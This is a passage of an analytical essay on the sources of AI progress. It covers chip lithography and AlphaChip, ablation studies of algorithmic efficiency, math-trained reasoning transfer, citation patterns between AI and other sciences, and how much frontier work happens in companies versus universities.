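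Physics may become more important as current chip-making methods reach their limits. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold with current technology, and about a millionfold before they approach a physical limit on the energy that ordinary computing needs. If chips improved by 49% a year, they would reach the hundredfold mark in less than twelve years. To go much further, chipmakers would probably need new materials or a new kind of device, and work on these would have to begin long before then.

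### From the laboratory to the data centre

A laboratory can demonstrate a new kind of lithography with a single image, but a factory needs a machine that prints more than a hundred wafers an hour and runs for years with few breakdowns. ASML delivered its first pre-production EUV machine in 2010, but it took years to get the light source to the target of 250 watts, which allowed 125 wafers an hour. Jos Benschop, who led the company's EUV research from 1997, had predicted volume production by 2006 and admitted in 2019 that he had been off by 13 years.

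The mirrors, masks, chemical coatings and design software all had to work together, so improving one part was never enough. Chipmakers then needed one or two further generations of chips to learn how to use the machines. A new coating that works in existing machines could reach factories much sooner, but chipmakers would still have to test it on their own production lines before printing chips in large numbers and selling them to companies building data centres.

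### Whether AI can shorten the wait

AI might speed up one part of this process, chip design. The best-known attempt is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. It places them one at a time and learns from a score based on wire length and how crowded the layout is. In 2021 its creators reported in *Nature* that it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in less than six hours. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) adds that Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in three further generations of its TPU chips, for 10 blocks in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third.

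In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) doubt that AlphaChip beats older methods. Goldie and colleagues had objected that an earlier version of their tests used outdated chip technology and gave AlphaChip too little computing power, too little training and no practice on other chips. In the revised study, Cheng and colleagues used Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, ran almost ten times as many programs to gather experience, trained for twice as long as Google suggests, and added 7-nanometre designs.

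AlphaChip still did not clearly outperform the alternatives. *Simulated annealing*, a search method that IBM researchers developed in the 1980s based on the slow cooling of metals, produced shorter wiring in seven of nine cases, while AlphaChip had better signal timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts did better overall in five of six cases. For one large chip, AlphaChip took 64 hours and used 24 times as much computing as annealing. A commercial program finished the same chip in about 20 minutes, with the shortest wiring of all.

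Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Google keeps most of its chip designs secret. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip clearly beat two leading commercial programs in a blind internal test in 2020, but software licences prevent them from publishing the comparison. Both sides also have a stake in the outcome, since Goldie's team created AlphaChip and Kahng helped create one of its rivals. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) suggests the problem remains open. It favours learning from human experts' layouts, partly because a good layout depends on things like power delivery as well as wiring.

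Even if Google's claims about AlphaChip are right, it shortens only a small part of the wait for a new chip. Google sent the layouts for its Trillium chip to the factory in October 2022, and the chip first appears in Epoch AI's sales data in the third quarter of 2024. Placing the blocks instantly would not have shortened those two years. Better layouts can still make a chip faster or more efficient. Newer AI agents may take over much more of the design work, but the chip would still have to be manufactured and tested.

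### Ideas and manufacturing knowledge

Ho and colleagues released their code with their paper, so anyone with a GPU could try diffusion at once. EUV researchers also published much of their work, and from 1999 they met every year at an international workshop. Yet Canon and Nikon, two leading lithography companies, gave up on EUV in 2009 and 2011. ASML makes only about 15% of each machine and depends on some 5,000 suppliers for the rest. Much of the necessary knowledge was in the suppliers' factories and their engineers' experience, and nobody could copy it from a paper. Forethought expects unwritten knowledge to slow down AI as well, because chip researchers often pass their skills directly to apprentices and leave little written material for a model to learn from.

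Ideas can also go unused for a long time. Diffusion models took five years to produce good pictures, and the physics behind them was much older. They spread within months once someone had shown that they worked. AI systems that can read the scientific literature and test promising methods may shorten this delay for ideas that need only code and some computing time to test. They could help much less with a new kind of mirror, which someone still has to make, polish and try out in a machine.

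EUV was unusually difficult, and most chip improvements arrive sooner. But even a major discovery in optics or materials this year would probably not make AI computing cheaper for many years, although hardware research has five times the weight of software research in the growth model of Davidson and colleagues. The same delay would protect AI companies if university physics suddenly stopped, because chipmakers would keep improving their products for years with existing discoveries.

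## Experiments on what makes models better

Tracing Muon to numerical analysis, or AI chips to X-ray telescopes, shows that an idea reached AI, but not how much worse AI would be without it. Researchers can measure this directly by training two models that differ in one respect and comparing them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for many of the changes developers made to language models between 2012 and 2023.

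They wanted to explain a 2024 estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold over those years. Anson Ho and colleagues had made the estimate by comparing hundreds of published language models.

### Taking innovations out one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, hundreds of thousands of times smaller than Kimi K2. In each ablation, they replaced one part with an older version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

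| Newer part | What it replaced | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| The AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.7 to 1.9-fold |
| Rotary encoding, which marks word order by rotation | Fixed wave patterns | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a rule for how strongly artificial neurons respond | An earlier rule, GeLU | 1.17-fold |
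| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | Older schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

Even these modest figures overstate what each change contributes. If the separate gains multiplied, undoing four of the changes together should have increased the compute needed to train the model by a factor of about 3.5, but the actual factor was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did originally. They also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it, as happened with Muon.

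Before the transformer, the leading design was the *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. At this tiny scale, the complete modern recipe was six to eight times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested: threefold for better data, 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens, and twofold for *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The combined gain was about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

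### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing factor appeared when they compared designs at many scales instead of one. They trained LSTMs, transformers built roughly as in 2017, and modern transformers, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. No model can predict text perfectly, so they assumed a floor of 1.9 below which loss cannot fall, and fitted the rest with

loss above the floor = A × C^(−α)

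where C is compute and A and α (alpha) are constants for each design. A larger α means that extra compute helps more.

| Design | α | Fall in loss above the floor with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

The gap of five percentage points compounds, so by these fits each tenfold increase in compute makes the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.4 times as large. The two transformers have almost the same α, so the refinements that separate them save roughly the same amount at any size.

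Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose benefit grows in this way, a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into the model, so that ten times the compute would mean a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times the data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper recommended a more even split, which by Gundlach and colleagues' formula means a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times the data. The two rules perform about equally well at 10^20 calculations, and the Chinchilla rule does increasingly better above that.

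Gundlach and colleagues use a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 calculations for 2023. At that budget, the extrapolated gains are 352-fold for the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold for everything else they included. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain is 6.5 times as large.

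The total is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives 6,930-fold for the same period, and the LSTM results come from runs about a hundred thousand times smaller than the budgets they are meant to describe. If the difference in α between LSTMs and transformers were a quarter smaller or larger, with the measured losses at 10^16 calculations unchanged, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Still, the same two changes contribute the most in every version. The list of important changes may be slightly too short, because Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies in which mixture-of-experts also helps more at larger scale, and cuts the computation needed sevenfold or even twentyfold instead of twofold.

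### How fast efficiency is rising, and compared with what

These results make the usual yearly figures for algorithmic efficiency hard to interpret. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then done nothing but buy more chips. Compared with an LSTM, their models would have seemed more efficient every year, although nobody had thought of anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year when the yardstick is an LSTM, and nothing at all when it is an ordinary transformer. (They assume here that mixture-of-experts saves a constant twofold.)

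Most estimates come from the test scores of released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale and finds that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year, or ninefold by another method, with a range from 3 to 40. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year.

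Such estimates depend on separating the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, and companies do not choose the size of their training runs at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, observes that the statistics behind one estimate imply a much smaller benefit from extra data than controlled experiments do. A first-pass correction would divide the exponential growth rate by nine, which would lower Anson Ho and colleagues' estimate from threefold a year to about 13% a year.

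Experiments also give lower figures than test scores do. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation works out at 2.1-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 calculations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and data together improved it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

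This result supports Millidge's argument that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data, at least for small models. Patel and Han warn that it may not hold for large models, because a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think the main value of new recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot detect.

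Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year is much higher, partly because it includes training after the first stage of predicting text. The same article explains that such a figure looks suspicious because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ a million-fold in efficiency, yet their designs are not that different. Better data and gains that grow with scale could help explain so large a difference, though the article leaves open whether these effects are big enough.

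### Where the large gains came from

Neither of the two dominant changes depended on a new discovery in biology, mathematics or physics. The transformer came from work on machine translation, and its inventors tested it against earlier translation systems, as *The novelty exposed* (2026) recounts. The Chinchilla researchers ran a scientific experiment on AI itself. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, then tested their rule by training a smaller model on enough extra data to use as much compute as a larger one.

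Other sciences contributed more to these experiments through people than through ideas. Kaplan, the former physicist, and his colleagues fitted model performance with a type of curve that is standard in physics, but the Chinchilla paper corrected their advice on how to divide compute.

The smaller improvements also seem to have depended little on recent progress in other sciences. Rotary encoding uses the mathematics of rotation, which is centuries old. Noam Shazeer, who introduced SwiGLU, offered no explanation of why it worked and credited "divine benevolence". In Patel and Han's experiment, scientific papers didn't seem to help much as training data either. The Pile, a collection that includes biomedical and physics papers, did worse than web pages that Reddit users had recommended. But the tests concerned everyday English, and Patel and Han expect the Pile to do better at larger scales.

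In these experiments, physics matters more through chips than through ideas. If the largest efficiency gains appear only as compute grows, cheaper chips cause part of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 calculations. Forecasters who treat better chips and better algorithms as separate causes will miss this effect. However, most of the extra compute came from higher spending rather than better chips.

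### Whether anyone could have spotted them cheaply

A researcher with little compute could have recognised the transformer's advantage. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, even the 2017-style version was about five times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 calculations, which a good GPU of the time could do in a few minutes. Their final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs. The Chinchilla rule, by contrast, gives almost no advantage below 10^20 calculations. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the rule came late because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs.

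Small tests can also make a change look better than it is. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A neuroscientist's new learning rule might look useless on a university's computers but be valuable on a frontier laboratory's, or the reverse, and only the laboratory could find out.

Cunningham and colleagues add that the pattern may reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies expected to have more compute each year, so they had reason to develop methods that use it. With fixed compute, they might have found methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories to some extent do now. Forethought expects growing compute to make good ideas easier to spot. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so someone would soon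 have noticed the improvement. If so, outside theory becomes less necessary as compute grows, because trial and error gives clearer results.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Gundlach and colleagues' analysis ends in 2023, just before developers began training models to reason step by step. Much of that training uses mathematical problems, so other experiments test whether training on mathematics also improves a model at other tasks.

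*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same set of math problems. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, with the wrong ones filtered out. In *reinforcement learning*, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. Each score below is the average percentage over four tests.

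| Tests | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, following instructions and other everyday tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Both methods made the model much better at mathematics, but imitation damaged everyday abilities such as following instructions, where the model's score fell from 69 to 42. Reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged. A planning test accounts for much of the gain on the middle group of tests. Without that test, the model trained by imitation gained less than one point and the model trained by reinforcement learning gained about ten. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the score on difficult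 science questions from 43 to 58.

Huan and colleagues then found that reinforcement learning had changed the model's internal activity and choice of words less than supervised training had. On mathematical problems, reinforcement learning mostly changed how likely the model was to use logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas supervised training also changed its use of many words unrelated to the task. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own attempts, so it stays close to what it already does, which probably protects its other skills. Huan and colleagues found the same difference among more than 20 publicly available models.

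Other researchers doubt that the training method is the real cause. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticises Huan and colleagues for stopping supervised training relatively early. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) finds that supervised training can generalise as well as or better than reinforcement learning when the examples are suitable. The dispute continued in November 2026, when *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) compared the two methods on twelve general tasks and examined how the source and amount of supervised data affect the results.

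For outside science, it matters more whether the mathematics itself causes the improvement, and several results suggest that much of the benefit comes from elsewhere. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers. This improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematical problems did. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model with four billion parameters got better at mathematics when it trained on science, logic or puzzles. Its science improved only partly with training in other fields, and its logic and puzzle-solving hardly improved without practice on the same kind of problem. The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and almost any practice in reasoning helped it use that knowledge.

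Some of the improvement is not in reasoning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which just ten worked examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model, which suggests that the model had mainly learned the form of an answer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find cases that break false mathematical statements, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The initial score was low largely because the model did not give its answers in the required form.

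### Turning a science into training material

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and some sciences provide this much more easily than others. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) compares numerical answers with known ones, runs code against test cases, and uses a trained model to judge answers that could take many forms. None of these methods is perfect, and *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) notes that a faulty program can pass a short list of tests. It gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning improved programming less than mathematics.

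Lean gives a much stricter signal. A mathematician or a model writes a statement in Lean's language, the model attempts a proof, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows. Accepted proofs can earn a reward or become examples for the next round of training. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) assembled about a billion tokens of training material, including Lean code from public websites, ordinary solutions to problems, and proofs that another model had produced.

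Mathematicians built much of Lean's library of definitions and theorems for their own use, so AI developers who train on it benefit from work done for mathematics. But statements written in Lean are scarce, so *Pythagoras-Prover* (Cohen and Giunchiglia, 2026) generates variants of existing ones and trains its models on easy proofs before hard ones. Adding training material may bring only a small gain. *Euclean* (2026) translated geometry problems into Lean and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the proofs that Lean accepted, and the share of problems the model could prove rose from 13.6% to 15.1%.

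Most answers in biology can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. *BioAlchemy* (2026) turns published papers into problems with checkable answers, which lets a model practise on what biologists already know. Learning from new measurements requires an experiment for each example. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) studies xenobots, small moving clumps of frog cells that respond to an electric pulse. Each training example needs an instruction, a pulse and a recorded result. The researchers used recordings that a laboratory had made for other purposes, and first had to separate the pulse's effects from movements that would have happened anyway. A cheaper, less noisy instrument would make it easier to collect examples and identify the pulse's effects.

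### What these experiments leave unmeasured

None of these experiments varies the pace of research in another field. Replacing a transformer with an LSTM measures how much the transformer improves a model, but not how much later it would have been invented if its inventors had worked on something else. Researchers can also remove only what they know about. If an idea from statistics shaped a dozen parts of a modern model, removing one part would reveal very little of the idea's influence.

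The transfer experiments vary how much mathematics a model trains on, while the amount of known mathematics stays the same. Most of the problems are of the kind set in school competitions, and all have known answers, so Huan and colleagues could have run the same experiment without any mathematics proved in the last fifty years.

A closer test would be to train two identical models, one on Lean's library as it stood in 2020 and the other on the current version, with the same compute and number of tokens, and compare them on tasks outside mathematics. But most of what mathematicians have added since 2020 is older mathematics formalized in Lean. To isolate the effect of discovery, researchers would have to train on recently proved theorems separately, and Lean may contain too few of them to make a measurable difference.

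## What AI papers cite and who invented the methods in use

Ablations measure how much a method improves a model, but not where the method came from. Citations give some indication of that, and databases of them show which fields AI researchers draw on. For a few dozen methods used in well-known language models, researchers have also checked the original papers to see who wrote them.

### From philosophy and psychology to mathematics

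*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traces AI's references from 1950 to the late 2010s. It uses the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers and the references between them, and accounts for how many papers each field produces. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. AI researchers also came to rely less on psychology and cognitive science, according to *evolution of AI*, a summary on the website of Iyad Rahwan, one of Frank's co-authors.

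This agrees with the case histories, in which Sutton borrowed from animal psychology in the 1980s and Muon's designers borrowed from numerical analysis in 2024. But part of the shift may reflect AI's own growth. Researchers in 1960 had few AI papers to cite and had to look elsewhere, but by 2018 there were many thousands. Geography is an odd entry, and its presence may be due more to how the database labels old papers than to what AI researchers read. The data end before GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so they don't show current practice.

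### Statistics as a supplier

The more recent *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. The researchers looked up the discipline that OpenAlex, an open database of papers, assigns to each cited work, and calculated each discipline's share. Statistics, statistical physics and related disciplines supply about 30% of what machine learning takes from other fields. Engineering disciplines, such as control and electronics, supply another 20%. The study describes the flow back to statistics as limited, but bases this on a diagram and gives no number.

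The researchers also measured how widely each paper's references are spread, using a formula called entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of the paper's references that go to one discipline. A paper that cites only one discipline scores 0, and the score rises as the references spread more evenly over more disciplines. Machine-learning papers average about 1.9 and papers in the other AI subfields about 1.5. If the logarithms are natural, 1.9 corresponds to references divided equally among six or seven disciplines, and 1.5 to four or five. These scores hardly changed between 2000 and 2024, so AI advanced greatly while its researchers drew on about as wide a range of disciplines as before.

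OpenAlex's subject labels are a weak point. By the same method, over 80% of citations in research on web search come from computational mechanics, the simulation of physical processes such as bending metal and flowing air. Search engineers have little use for that, so OpenAlex has probably mislabelled a lot of ordinary computer science. Some of the statistical physics in machine-learning papers may be mislabelled too.

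*Directed Hypergraphs* (2026), by contrast, examined a collection of papers centred on statistics and found that statistics papers had come to cite computer science more often than the reverse. Between 2011 and 2015, statistics papers cited computer science 31 times, and computer science papers cited statistics 53 times. Between 2021 and 2024, statistics papers cited computer science 181 times, and computer science papers cited statistics 23 times. The numbers are small and come from a selected group of authors, and computer science is much broader than machine learning. Still, they are a reason to doubt that statistics borrows little from machine learning. Machine-learning researchers may continue to cite statistics heavily while statisticians increasingly borrow from them.

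### How often AI researchers cite their own community

Large fields attract many citations just by being large. To correct for this, researchers divide the actual number of citations by the number expected by chance:

ratio = citations from A to B ÷ citations expected if A's authors chose papers at random

If community B wrote 30% of the papers and community A cited papers at random, B would receive 30% of A's citations. If B receives 60%, the ratio of actual to expected citations is 2.

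Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, applied this measure to 32,559 papers on language processing, computer vision and machine learning from 2015 to 2024. They report that in the last three of those years, each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. However, software inferred most of the links behind that result, largely from similarities between the texts, so they are not actual citations. When the researchers repeated the calculation with 138,049 actual citations, they got ratios of 1.99 to 2.26.

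About 82% of the citations by language researchers went to other language papers, compared with about 65% within machine learning and about 64% within vision. These percentages come from multiplying each ratio by the community's share of the papers. Vision researchers cited machine learning papers 1.12 times as often as chance would predict. Language researchers cited vision papers only 0.06 times as often as chance would predict.

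*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* uses a similar ratio and gets much higher scores, from 4.4 to 5.3, for vision, language and web search. The higher scores don't mean that its communities are more isolated, because it divides AI into five communities instead of three, and the highest possible ratio rises as a community's share of the papers gets smaller. A community with half of the papers can score at most about 2, while one with a tenth can score up to about 10.

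Both calculations compare AI communities only with each other. Muntakim and colleagues count a reference only if it leads to another paper in their collection, so a citation of a physics journal is not counted. They also use a single conference, NeurIPS, to represent machine learning. These ratios therefore cannot be used to test whether ideas reach AI more slowly from biology than they pass between language and vision research, as one might expect if they pass slowly even between those two fields.

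### Who invented the methods inside two models

A reference shows at most that an author knew of a paper. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, started instead from methods used in two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had published unusually detailed accounts of their training. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and estimated how much computation the experiments in each original paper used.

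The list credits 29 of the innovations, or 81%, to companies and 7, or 19%, to universities. The difference is greatest among innovations that needed a lot of computation:

| Calculations used in the original paper | From companies | From universities |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^21, including negligible amounts | 12 | 6 |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | 6 | 0 |
| Over 10^22 | 11 | 1 |

Half of the innovations needed fewer than 10^21 calculations, which eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips could do in about four days at 40% of their top speed. Universities produced a third of the innovations in that half. Barnett estimates that about half of the list would still have been possible if nobody could use more computation than went into GPT-2, or more than eight H100s. So a scientist with a modest budget could have developed many of the methods in these models.

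That is becoming harder. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of computation, the amount needed has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this growth continued until 2028, a typical innovation in this group would take about 10^24 calculations, a thousand times the limit in the first row of the table. The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. Some methods that need few calculations still need many chips at once. For example, NVIDIA's researchers tested one way of dividing a model among chips on hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

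Universities' share also seems to be shrinking. They produced four of the ten innovations from before 2020, but only three of the 26 since then. One reason may be that developers favour their own work, since five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. But even without those five, universities would have only three of the 21 recent innovations. The change fits Frank's observation from the older citation data, in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, that companies were overtaking universities as the central hubs of AI research.

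Assigning each innovation to either a company or a university hides some joint work. Barnett credits the transformer to industry, but one of its eight authors, Aidan Gomez, was a University of Toronto student interning at Google. A simple count also gives a small refinement the same weight as the transformer. Weighting the innovations by the compute they save would probably increase the companies' share, because the transformer and the Chinchilla rule both came from Google's laboratories.

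*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), an earlier study from Epoch AI, lists 26 innovations used in the ten largest language models with published designs. Google, not counting DeepMind, was responsible for 14 of them, OpenAI for five and Meta for three. Counting an innovation once for every model that used it gives 55, 19 and 13, nearly the same proportions. The list can't be used to measure universities' share because it leaves out methods whose authors all worked at universities, such as the optimizer Adam.

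### What the inventors credited

Computer scientists led all seven university projects on Barnett's list, so an innovation's university origin doesn't show that it came from another science. Any contribution from biology, physics or mathematics to these 36 innovations is more likely to appear in the work that the original papers cite.

The transformer paper cites about 40 works on neural networks and language, and none from biology, physics or pure mathematics. This matters because the transformer saved more compute than any other innovation in the ablation studies.

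Other papers on the list do credit work from outside AI. Byte-pair encoding, which cuts text into the pieces that a language model reads, began as a way to compress files. Philip Gage described it in a programmers' magazine in 1994. His program finds the most common pair of bytes in a file, replaces it with an unused byte, and repeats. In 2015 Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch adapted the method to merge common pairs of letters, so a translation program could build rare words from familiar parts.

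FlashAttention, from 2022, makes attention faster by moving less data between a chip's small, fast memory and its larger, slower one. The FlashAttention paper credits a principle from a 1988 paper by Alok Aggarwal and Jeffrey Vitter, who calculated how much data a computer must move between its memory and a disk to sort a long list. Their work was theoretical computer science and was not aimed at AI.

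The best example of help from a natural science is *warp specialization*, a way of programming GPUs. A GPU runs threads in small groups called warps, and programmers usually give every warp the same job. In 2014 Michael Bauer, Sean Treichler and Alex Aiken were writing software to simulate the chemistry of burning fuel, which involves so many reactions that the usual approach ran slowly. They gave different warps different parts of the chemistry. Ten years later, DeepSeek used the technique to let some warps send data between chips while others carried on calculating. Even in this case, chemistry's contribution was a difficult problem, which computer scientists solved.

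All of these borrowed ideas were old by the time AI developers used them. Byte-pair encoding was used for file compression 21 years before it was used for translation, and the principle behind FlashAttention was 34 years old when FlashAttention applied it. AI papers spread much faster among researchers. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons*, those with at least 25 citations now take about 700 days on average to collect their first 25, compared with 1,150 in the early 2000s. All these borrowed ideas would still have been available if all research outside AI had stopped in 2015.

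### Old mathematics that the lists leave out

Catalogues may undercount outside science because the oldest ideas are the hardest to trace. Cottier and colleagues left out *weight decay* because they could not determine where it began. This method shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step and is an essential part of AdamW. The AdamW paper credits it to a 1988 paper on neural networks by Stephen Hanson and Lorien Pratt, but Cottier and colleagues found that it could go back as far as a 1943 paper by the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov on *inverse problems*, which involve working out causes from measured effects.

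For each innovation they did include, they searched the references of a survey or of one of the large models' own papers, and took the origin to be the earliest paper they could reach that introduced the method. This stops the search at the first person to apply an idea to AI, so a method that an AI researcher adapted from physics counts as the AI researcher's invention. The rule is reasonable for their purpose of comparing companies, but unsuitable for measuring spillovers.

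Even within AI, deciding where a method originated can take judgement. Cottier and colleagues credit a paper by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli for rescaling signals before each layer, one of the changes tested in the ablations. The developers of one large model credited GPT-2 and BERT instead, and GPT-2's developers had credited an earlier paper on image recognition.

### Use without citation, and citation without use

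Scientists also stop citing ideas once everyone knows them. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". The transformer paper uses Boltzmann's formula but does not cite Boltzmann. AI researchers also don't cite anyone for calculus, which they need to train neural networks. They learned these things at university, so the ideas that AI depends on most may be the ones its papers cite least. But an idea has usually been around for decades before people stop citing it, so most of these uncited ideas come from old science.

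The opposite error is to count references that had no influence. Authors also cite papers to place their work in context, make it look more rigorous or satisfy reviewers. VentureBeat's *Why a slow movement for machine learning could be a good thing* (2020) reports a complaint by the AI researchers Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt that some machine-learning papers use mathematics to impress readers or obscure a point rather than clarify it. They were complaining about equations, not references, but a paper with unnecessary equations probably also cites mathematics it did not need. Muntakim and colleagues provide a little evidence that citations overstate how widely methods spread. Real citations crossed between AI communities 35% to 100% more often than the links they inferred from similar texts, probably because researchers cite papers for many reasons besides using a similar method.

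Databases also introduce errors. OpenAlex keeps separate records for different versions of a paper, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* gives the OpenAlex count for the transformer paper as 6,466 citations in one place and 21,210 in another, against 206,819 in Google Scholar. OpenAlex is least reliable for some of the papers that matter most to frontier AI. Cottier and colleagues found that another database, Semantic Scholar, counted on average 1.9 times as many citations as OpenAlex for papers by companies, and 4.2 times as many for OpenAI's papers. OpenAlex had also linked so few papers to OpenAI that the researchers had to add 82 by hand, which doubled the total.

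No database or catalogue covers methods that companies keep secret. Cottier and colleagues had to leave out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 because too little information about them was public. There is no way to know whether those models use more or fewer methods from other sciences than the published ones do.

Barnett's list also leaves out everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning on mathematical problems and Lean proofs, where mathematicians' recent work is most likely to have helped.

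## How separate company laboratories are from universities

Most of the recent methods on Barnett's list came from companies, and the list covers only what companies chose to publish. If the leading laboratories work apart from universities, discoveries made elsewhere might have little chance of reaching AI. The size of the gap depends on the measure, since companies build nearly all the notable models but universities write most of the papers.

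### Who builds the models

In 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that the share of the ten largest AI models built by companies rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They also found that companies, alone or with universities, held the best score on 20 standard tests 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

Companies have kept that lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, universities built one, and companies and universities built five together. Figures for 2026 are still incomplete.

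These counts come from Epoch AI, and Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* explains the definitions. A model is notable if it improved on the best previous result, was highly cited, had over a million monthly users, was historically important, or cost over a million dollars to train. The cost and user criteria almost automatically favour companies. A joint model counts as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side, so the transformer paper, with one university author out of eight, would not qualify. The data are therefore good evidence of who can afford large models, but poor evidence of where the ideas in them came from.

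### Who has the compute

The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals 17.1 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI. Large cloud companies account for most of this growth. In 2024, by comparison, Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s for academic AI research.

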